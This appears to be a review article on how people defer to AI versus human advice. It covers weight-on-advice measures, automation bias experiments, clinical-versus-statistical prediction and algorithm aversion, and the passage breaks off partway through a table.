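# Deference to AI and to human sources: how people judge their claims, and whether the difference will last

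## What deference to a source is and how it is measured

Epistemic deference is adopting a claim, or moving towards it, because of who or what made it rather than because one has checked it. People can check only a small part of what they believe, so everyone defers to sources such as doctors, newspapers or a friend who knows about cars. Since the 1950s psychologists, and later computer scientists, economists and philosophers, have asked whether people defer to machines in the same way. The machines used to be statistical formulas and autopilots. Now they are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and produce fluent answers on almost any subject, whether or not the answers are right.

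Suppose a patient with high blood pressure asks her doctor whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The doctor tells her to avoid it because it can weaken the effect of her blood pressure tablets. Now suppose a chatbot gives her the same advice, word for word. She might have preferred to ask the doctor, and she might think the advice less reliable when it comes from the chatbot. She might follow the advice from one source but not the other, and she might check the leaflet in the box only after the chatbot's answer. Which source she prefers, how she rates a claim, how far she follows it and how strictly she checks it are four separate facts about her, and any one of them is a poor guide to the others.

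An asymmetry is a difference in how people treat a human and a machine source when the claim, or the track record behind it, is the same. This condition matters because one source may have better evidence than the other. If a doctor has a patient's blood tests and a chatbot has only a one-line question, treating them alike could be a mistake. Philosophers dispute whether an asymmetry between equal sources is ever justified, but experimenters can measure whether one exists.

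### Trust, reliance and deference

Most of the literature uses the word "trust", which is too broad. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate the judgement that a source merits trust, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour, such as revising an opinion after a recommendation. Psychologists usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, similarly distinguishes trust, which is accepting that vulnerability, from reliance, which is acting on the advice. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because trust presupposes good will or commitment from the trusted party. Everett and colleagues answer that people may treat AI systems as things they can trust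 even if the philosophers are right, and that the evidence suggests they do.

Deference is narrower than reliance. A patient who reads the chatbot's explanation, looks up the interaction in a pharmacology reference and then avoids ibuprofen has acted on the advice, but she has not deferred. Experimenters see only what people do, so they cannot always tell whether someone deferred. Any movement towards advice that is just a number is close to pure deference, but when a chatbot also gives arguments, some of the movement is ordinary persuasion.

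Over-reliance means following a source more than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means following it less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses simpler definitions for single decisions, where over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These definitions make cases easy to count, but using them means judging people in hindsight. Someone who follows a source that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes accept wrong advice without being unreasonable.

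A few narrower terms recur in the literature. Automation bias is relying on a machine instead of checking other evidence, and so acting on its wrong output or missing something it failed to flag. Algorithm aversion is choosing or believing a human source over an algorithm that is at least as accurate. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it is labeled as coming from a person. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that a person or an AI gives to please someone rather than because it is warranted.

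### The judge-adviser experiment

Much of the evidence on how far people follow advice comes from a procedure that psychologists devised in the 1990s to study advice between people. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) describe its standard form in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. A participant, the "judge", estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an estimate that an "adviser" made independently, and gives a final estimate. To study advice from machines, experimenters use an algorithm or a chatbot as the adviser, or tell the judge that the adviser is one. Studies with an AI as the adviser surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

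The usual measure is weight on advice, which is how far the judge moves from her first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 150, and gives a final estimate of 130. She has moved 30 of the 50 units between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she ended halfway between the two, and 1 that she adopted the advice. The weight falls outside this range if she moves past the advice or away from it. A final estimate of 160 gives 1.2, and one of 90 gives −0.2.

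The ratio becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 102, a small revision to 104 scores 2.0. Researchers therefore trim the data, which affects the weights they report. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment, dropped every case in which the gap was under five units and limited the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. On that measure, participants gave a personal AI a weight of 0.41 and a human expert 0.44. A statistical model fitted to the same rounds put both at 0.55. Both methods show roughly equal weights for the two sources but differ on how large those weights are, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies.

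Average weights can also mislead. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice-taking experiments and found that the weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. People seem to decide first whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise weigh it. So an average weight of 0.5 may describe hardly anyone in the sample, and a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 may mean that a few more people adopted the advice completely while everyone else responded as before.

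Many questions have no scale along which an answer can move, so researchers count how often people switch to the source's answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. Counting agreement with the AI would overstate deference, because it includes cases where the participant would have given that answer anyway. Suppose a participant and an AI agree on seven questions out of ten before she sees its advice, and she then changes her mind on one of the other three. Her final answers match the AI's 80 per cent of the time, although she followed it on only a third of the questions where they had disagreed.

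Low weights are normal, whoever the adviser is. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and Bednarik and Schultze describe this under-use of advice as a common finding. A participant who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.3 may therefore be showing confidence in her own judgment rather than distrust of algorithms.

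### How much weight advice deserves

To say that 0.3 is too little, one needs a benchmark, and for numerical estimates there is one. Let s be the typical size of the judge's own error (strictly, its standard deviation) and a that of the adviser's. Assume that neither of them leans systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. If the judge gives the advice a weight w, the expected squared error of her final estimate is (1 − w)²s² + w²a². The first part shrinks as w grows and the second part swells. The total is smallest at

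w = s² ÷ (s² + a²)

With s = 20 and a = 10, the best weight on the advice is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. The judge's own estimate still gets a fifth of the weight, even though her errors are twice as large, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined estimate has a typical error of about 8.9, compared with 10 for the adviser's alone. If the judge and adviser are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5.

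Errors are often not independent. A judge and an adviser who learned from the same sources will tend to go wrong in the same direction. With a correlation r between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (s² − rsa) ÷ (s² + a² − 2rsa)

a result that Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, trace to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. Keep s = 20 and a = 10 and let r be 0.5. Then rsa is 100, and the weight is 300 ÷ 300, exactly 1.0. The judge should drop her own estimate altogether, since it now carries no information that the advice lacks. At still higher correlations the best weight passes 1. That looks absurd at first, but if both estimates have probably missed on the same side, and hers by more, then the truth probably lies beyond the advice.

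This arithmetic works better for a researcher who knows how accurate everyone is than for someone who has to guess. Bednarik and Schultze calculate the effect of misjudging the difference in ability. If the judge overrates herself threefold in the example with independent errors, she gives the advice a weight of about 0.57 when 0.8 would be best, and her typical error is 10.3, slightly worse than if she had copied the adviser. Professional forecasters have a similar problem. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain that "optimal" weights calculated from past data often do worse than a plain average because the weights are themselves estimates, and their errors add to the error of the forecast.

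The benchmark also shows why asymmetry and over-reliance are separate matters. Suppose a judge favours a machine, giving it a weight of 0.6 and an equally accurate person 0.4. If her own errors are twice as large as theirs and independent of them, each adviser should get 0.8. She then under-uses both, and should correct her bias by giving the person more weight rather than the machine less. If she is as accurate as they are, each should get 0.5, so she relies too much on the machine and too little on the person. A judge who gives both 0.95 shows no asymmetry but over-relies on each. The difference between the two weights is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge relies too much or too little on either adviser.

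### Three kinds of experiment

In a label comparison, the content is identical and only the stated source differs. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people answers to medical questions and attributed them to a physician, an AI chatbot, or both. In the first of their two studies, 1,050 participants rated the "physician" answers as more reliable and more empathetic. The great strength of this design is that the label must have produced the difference, since the words were the same.

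Comparing responses to different source labels is artificial and usually involves deception. ChatGPT drafted every answer in that study and a physician edited it, so the label was untrue for most participants. The design also depends on people noticing and remembering the label. In the second study, Reis and colleagues excluded 137 participants who named the wrong source at the end. Researchers cannot learn from a label comparison how people respond to what AI systems actually write, which differs from what doctors write in length, tone and accuracy.

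An adviser comparison uses real people and real AI systems. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, some after a live text chat with ChatGPT and some after a chat with another participant. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers. But the AI also wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 64.5 for the humans, and gave more facts and reasons. The higher rating may reflect trust in AI as a source, or it may reflect the effort that appeared to go into the advice. The human advisers were ordinary members of an online panel, so the result doesn't show whether people would trust AI more than a doctor. Also, only 64 per cent of those who chatted with a human believed that they had.

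Matching the human advice to the AI's would remove some of these differences. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics experiment on AI recommendations, points out that a human adviser picked for resembling the AI is no longer typical, and that participants may form odd beliefs about where such advice comes from.

Crossing the two designs works better. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took real physicians' answers from an online forum and a chatbot's answers to the same questions, and then labelled each kind sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The 1,454 participants whose data they analysed rated how far they trusted the answer, from 1 to 5:

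| | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrote it | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.94 | 3.58 |

The "physician" label raised ratings by 0.36 points whoever had written the answer, and chatbot authorship raised them by 0.82 points whatever the label. So people preferred the chatbot's answers but rated an answer lower when they were told it came from a machine. A label comparison alone would have shown only this penalty, and an adviser comparison with truthful labels would have shown only that the chatbot's answers scored higher (3.58 against 3.12). The physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and trained coders found their replies far more hurried than the chatbot's, so the 0.82-point difference is not a reliable estimate for doctors in general.

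Machine-only studies, such as *More Isn't Always Better* and much of the research on over-reliance, include no human adviser. They can measure how often people follow an AI when it is wrong, and what makes them stop. Without a human adviser for comparison, they can't show whether people treat AI and human advice differently, because people might follow a wrong doctor just as readily. This limit deserves more attention, because headlines often contrast credulity towards chatbots with a human standard that wasn't measured.

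The human in the comparison can also be the participant. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. A study of whether people prefer humans or machines therefore has to specify which human it means.

### Effect sizes, and why the measures disagree

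Studies use different scales, so researchers often express a difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the first study by Reis and colleagues, the "physician" label raised reliability ratings by d = 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of "physician" advice gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of "AI" advice about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. Maier and colleagues found a trust gap in favour of AI of d = 0.92, which corresponds to about 74 per cent.

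The standardized effect size, d, depends on which standard deviation the difference is divided by. Ruben and colleagues compared paired answers to the same questions and report d = 0.56 for the chatbot's advantage in empathy, a gap of 0.65 points. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, roughly 0.78, would give 0.83 and change the effect from "medium" to "large".

A large effect on ratings does not always come with an effect on behaviour. Participants in the donation experiment gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI and £28.30 after talking to a person, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, people said they were less willing to follow "AI" advice, yet 18.5 per cent saved a link to the supposed AI service, compared with 19.3 per cent for the supposed physicians' service. Stated preferences can also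 fail to predict how much people use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but neither preference affected how far the advice moved them. The distance between the advice and their initial belief mattered more, as did the adviser's confidence.

People can also follow advice from a source they rate as unreliable. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials.

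Some of this is probably real inconsistency. Rating a source takes little effort and carries no risk, while acting on advice involves both and also depends on what the person already wanted to do. But some of it comes from the measures. People answering a preference question compare two sources, whereas weight on advice measures their response to one piece of advice at a time. Harvey and De Baets suggest in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* that this difference could explain why two lines of forecasting research reached opposite conclusions about algorithms. Saving a link may show only curiosity. In the donation experiment, when advisers named a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. A participant who deferred completely to the AI would have given nearly the same amount as one who deferred completely to a person, so equal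 donations are weak evidence about which adviser had more influence.

Checking a source's claims is different from trusting the source or following its advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, trust in the system correlated only moderately with following its recommendation (r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between people), and people who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion scrutinised its reasoning less. Similarly, a patient who already suspected that ibuprofen was a bad idea may never read the leaflet if an AI or a person tells her the same thing.

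## 1954 to 2012: formulas rejected by experts, automation trusted by operators

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one of the first comparisons of human and mechanical judgement, made without a computer. He studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois and counted how many of 21 facts about each one, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, favoured or weighed against success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

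By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and Paul Meehl, a psychologist and psychotherapist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical prediction means thinking over the evidence and reaching a judgement, while statistical prediction means combining it by a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table. The rule did at least as well as the clinicians in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), a later defence of the book's conclusion. In an address published in 1956, Meehl credited clinicians with powers that would be very hard to duplicate, because a clinician is an organism like her client, but he thought those powers were unlikely to show in plain prediction.

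His argument concerned how people combine evidence and left open what kind they should gather. A 1941 study shows the difference. Phyllis Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Adding up the items by rule put about 81 per cent of 343 patients in the right outcome category, while psychiatric staff who discussed each case in conference did so for about 45 per cent. The therapy staff also judged the outcomes, which probably inflated the psychiatrists' score.

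### How strong the case for formulas was

Later evidence also favoured formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

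In nearly half the studies, formulas only matched the experts, so the popular summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. But in most studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and in no study did the formula have more information than the clinicians. Having a clerk apply a formula also costs far less than holding a case conference, so a tie is a good result for the formula.

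Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' judgements of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, all based on the same personality test, and fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements without using the correct diagnoses. Each equation predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician it modelled, because it applied that clinician's own weights the same way every time. The gain was small, but Grove and Meehl cite 15 replications.

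The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that the exact weights hardly matter. In 1974, he and Bernard Corrigan showed that even random weights did about as well as the models of judges, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. In a 1979 paper on what he called improper linear models, Dawes described a graduate admissions committee whose ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. An equally weighted sum of each applicant's test scores, college grades and college quality correlated 0.48 with those later ratings.

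A little algebra shows why crude weights work. Take two unrelated predictors, measured on the same scale, and suppose that the best formula weights them 2 to 1. Its scores and those of a formula that weights them equally will correlate at

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) ÷ (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.95

If the best formula's scores correlate 0.50 with the outcome, the crude formula's will correlate about 0.47. The loss is even smaller when the predictors are correlated with each other, as test scores and grades usually are. Choosing the right predictors takes expertise, but once someone has chosen them, simply adding them up gives most of the benefit of the best formula.

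### Why clinicians refused

Most practitioners went on predicting in their heads. Grove and Meehl answer 17 of their objections. Some clinicians thought it degrading to treat a patient as a number. Grove and Meehl reply that it is worse to use a less accurate method on someone because it feels warmer. Other clinicians said that statistics describe groups, but they had to deal with one unique person. Yet a patient considering an operation would want to know how often it kills people, even though she is unique.

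Meehl himself had raised the most interesting objection. If an equation gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, we should obviously ignore the equation. Clinicians argued that their patients' cases were full of such rare but decisive facts, which no formula included.

Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 100 patients and agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, so the 20 disagreements determine which is better overall. If the clinician is right in 12 of them, she beats the formula by four patients, and if she is right in only eight, she loses by four. Since clinicians rarely beat formulas overall, their departures from them must usually have been mistakes, or at best have broken even. Grove and Meehl admit a gap in this argument. Many disagreements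 come from inconsistency and poor weighting rather than any special fact, and these could hide a smaller number of good exceptions. They knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised overriding a formula only when the reason is about as clear as a broken leg.

They suggest that the resistance lasted because clinicians feared losing work, took pride in their profession, were attached to their theories, and generally disliked the idea that a machine can out-think a person. They give most weight to poor scientific training, since many clinicians had never heard of the comparisons. These explanations are plausible, but they are one side's account of its opponents, and nobody had tested them by experiment. The clinicians were also choosing between a formula and their own judgement, so their refusal shows that they relied too little on formulas, but not that they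 preferred human advice in general.

### ELIZA

While clinicians were resisting equations that worked, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, found that people took his program ELIZA far too seriously, even though it understood nothing they typed. ELIZA, which he described in 1966, searched a typed sentence for keywords, broke the sentence up according to a template, and rearranged the pieces into a reply. If someone mentioned her mother, it might ask her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can turn a patient's remarks into questions without seeming ignorant.

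Weizenbaum reported in the 1966 paper that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He was more alarmed that some psychiatrists had proposed developing such programs into automated therapy.

These are anecdotes, without a count of how many people reacted this way or a comparison with a human listener. They also have less to do with deference than later writers sometimes assume, because ELIZA mostly asked questions and made hardly any claims that a user could accept or reject. Weizenbaum's stories show that people confided in a machine and thought it understood them, but not whether they would have believed what it told them about a medicine.

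### Automation and the people left to watch it

By the 1980s computers were flying aircraft and running chemical plants for long stretches while people supervised. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider operators unreliable, then leave them the tasks the designers do not know how to automate, including handling emergencies. Operators' skills fade because they seldom use them. They also have to watch for rare failures, and people are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than the operators do, they may have no good way to tell when it has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training.

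In 1985 a China Airlines jumbo jet lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived steeply. It was badly damaged before the crew recovered control.

Operators can also neglect useful automation, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called "disuse" in a 1997 paper. They called over-reliance "misuse", and used "abuse" for designers' automation of a task without thought for the people involved. They linked disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber true ones even when a warning system is accurate. If a system detects 99 per cent of faults, gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong, and one check in 1,000 involves a fault, then 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. About ten alarms in eleven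 are false, and a crew that hears them every day may reasonably become slow to respond.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied how trust changes after errors. Students looked at photographs of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. They expected the detector to be good before they had used it, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. When the experimenters explained why the detector might sometimes go wrong, students found its errors easier to excuse, and their trust and reliance rose again whether or not the detector deserved it.

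### What the flight-simulator experiments found

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, named the two kinds of automation bias omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, someone misses a problem that the machine failed to flag. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

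*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over the session, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

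Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted each one. One student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about the design of modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the students without it. They got about 11 more right than the other students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having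 if all events mattered equally. It would have been harmful if an error on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error, which is easy to imagine in a real aircraft.

The students underrated the aid but still followed it when it was plainly wrong. It gave correct notice, and correct instructions, 94 per cent of the time, but they put both figures at about 82 per cent. Students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task, or that it made them more accurate, tended to make more errors of both kinds.

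Airline pilots made these errors too when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them in a simulator in 1998. Every pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although pilots had said in interviews that they would not do so on such a warning alone. Pilots were also likely to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. These false memories are a problem for any remedy that depends on pilots reporting how they reached a decision.

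### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

People may make commission errors because they don't check the gauges, or because they check them and believe the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, each time with different stated reliabilities and risks. Skitka scored each choice +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Nearly everyone followed the more reliable source. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also gave averages close to zero, though there the students leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something.

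Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look. That probably explains much of the result, but unlike busy pilots, students answering a questionnaire have plenty of time, and these students had read exactly how reliable each source was. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick themselves attributed commission errors partly to a belief that the automated aid had better judgement.

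In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both kinds of error in terms of attention. Someone who is doing several things at once has to divide her attention, and she is inclined to spend less of it on checking the machine because of her workload, her temperament and her experience that the machine is reliable. She looks at the raw instruments less often, or looks at them without taking in what they show. Usually nothing happens, because the machine is usually right, and she gradually comes to believe that checking is unnecessary. Meanwhile, her understanding of the situation gets worse. If the machine then misses a fault, she misses it too, and if it gives a wrong instruction, she follows it. When she notices a failure, she trusts the machine less and checks it more, until a run of good performance starts the process again.

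This account explains why people in experiments watched automation more carefully when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. It also explains why practice and expertise gave little protection, since experience with a reliable machine teaches people to stop checking.

Its weakness is that it can make sensible behaviour look like a bias. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued around 2000 that researchers cannot call an operator complacent for missing a failure until they have worked out how often the operator should have checked. If a machine is wrong once in 100 times, checking it every time is worth the effort only if missing an error is more than 100 times as bad as making a check. Below that level, a rational operator would miss some errors. In Skitka's simulator the aid failed on 12 events in 100, so the threshold was only about eight times, but a student earning course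 credit had little to lose by missing a gauge. The experiments are convincing evidence that people check less when they have an aid, but weaker evidence that they check less than they should.

The emphasis on competing tasks may also be too narrow. A later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found automation bias in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis, when the machine's answer was hard to verify. People can fail to check an answer because they don't know how, as well as because they are busy.

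### Crews, training and accountability

Aviation had long relied on a second pilot to catch mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a 2000 paper, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six events that the automation failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The pairs made as many errors of each kind as the people working alone. The co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems, which made monitoring harder, though real co-pilots have other work too.

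Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect, and telling participants that they must verify every instruction produced no reliable improvement. Teaching them about automation bias did help. Those who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This teaching did not reduce omission errors, which makes sense because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check, whereas nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an event that the aid has missed.

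The results on accountability were mixed. In the 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found clearer evidence that accountability helps in an experiment with students, published in 2000. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, while making them answerable for other parts of the task did not help. The instruction may have had little effect on the professional pilots because they already felt answerable.

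### Early evidence from medicine

Hospitals were by then using software to suggest diagnoses, warn about prescriptions and mark suspicious areas on scans. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from medicine and other fields. From the only four whose results they could pool, they roughly estimated that wrong advice from a system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent relative to having no system. At that rate, if 20 clinicians in 100 would make a certain mistake unaided, about 25 would make it after wrong advice.

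In one of the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed, clinicians abandoned a correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. The figure in Skitka's simulator was 65 per cent, but that was a share only of the occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction, while the medical figure is a share of all cases, including those where the clinician was already wrong or the advice was good. Most of the research found that people performed better overall with the systems than without them, as in the simulator.

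### Did people treat machines differently from people?

Most of these experiments were machine-only studies, so they could not show whether people trust machines more than they trust people, although by 2012 the work was commonly read as proof that people trust machines too much. Neither Skitka's control group nor the comparison groups behind the 26 per cent had an aid. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had tested automation bias statistically against a control condition. The written scenarios set a computer against gauges, which are also machines. In the crew experiment, the second person worked alongside the automated aid instead of replacing it. That experiment showed that a second person did not eliminate the bias, but it could not show whether people would have checked a human aid more carefully.

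The missing experiment would have been simple to run, with a person calling out the same events as the aid and making the same omissions and mistakes. A study cited in Skitka's report gave some reason to expect similar results. In that 1989 study, by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. People evidently relax when they share a job with other people too. Part of what researchers called automation bias may happen whenever someone hands over part of a task, whether to a machine or to a person.

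A few researchers did compare responses to human and machine advice. In 1998, Jaap Dijkstra and colleagues had 84 people read advice labelled as coming from either a human adviser or an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists). Although the arguments were the same, participants rated the expert system as more objective and more rational. In a 1999 study, Dijkstra found that many people followed an expert system's incorrect advice on legal cases. This shows over-reliance, but it doesn't show that they would have resisted the same advice from a lawyer.

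*The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students searched for camouflaged soldiers with either an automated aid or a human one. The students favoured the automated aid in questionnaires, but in practice they relied mostly on themselves and were more likely to neglect the automated aid than the human one.

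To explain the contradiction, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect. They therefore rate it highly at first, but notice its mistakes more because they are less surprised when a person gets something wrong. If that is right, a visible error should reduce trust in a machine more than the same error reduces trust in a person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues tested this directly in 2015.

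## 2009 to 2021: aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Dzindolet's explanation concerns how people react after a machine makes a mistake, but a label can reduce a machine's influence before anyone has seen it perform. For a 2009 paper, *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups of people the same stock price forecasts. One group believed the forecasts came from a human expert, and the other believed they came from a statistical method. The forecasts had more influence on the first group.

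However, the label told participants that the source was both human and an expert. The "statistical method" had no comparable credentials, so some of the extra weight may have come from respect for expertise.

### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing an algorithm err makes people less willing to use it. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They predicted each applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and later career success. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same facts.

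One of four groups of participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. A second saw the model's 15 forecasts and its errors, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

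The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants'. They correlated 0.53 with the students' real results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and using them would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But the model still made large errors. It was off by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants, and anyone who watched it for 15 rounds saw it miss badly several times.

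People who had watched the model perform were much less likely to bet on it. If about half of all participants chose the model, the test statistics imply that seeing both sets of forecasts lowered its share by about 40 percentage points, compared with people who had not seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues then ran two experiments on a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing air passengers. The participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, by roughly 15 percentage points in the larger experiment, which had 1,036 participants.

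Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

In four of this paper's five experiments, the human forecaster was the participant herself. Only the last, with 354 participants, offered a choice between the model and another person, so only it compares a human source with a machine source. The paper is still usually summarized as showing that people forgive humans for mistakes but not machines. The table shows average confidence in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5, among people with no practice and among people who had seen only that forecaster's results.

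| Experiment | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|
| Students, human is oneself | 3.04, then 2.49 | 2.70, then 2.47 |
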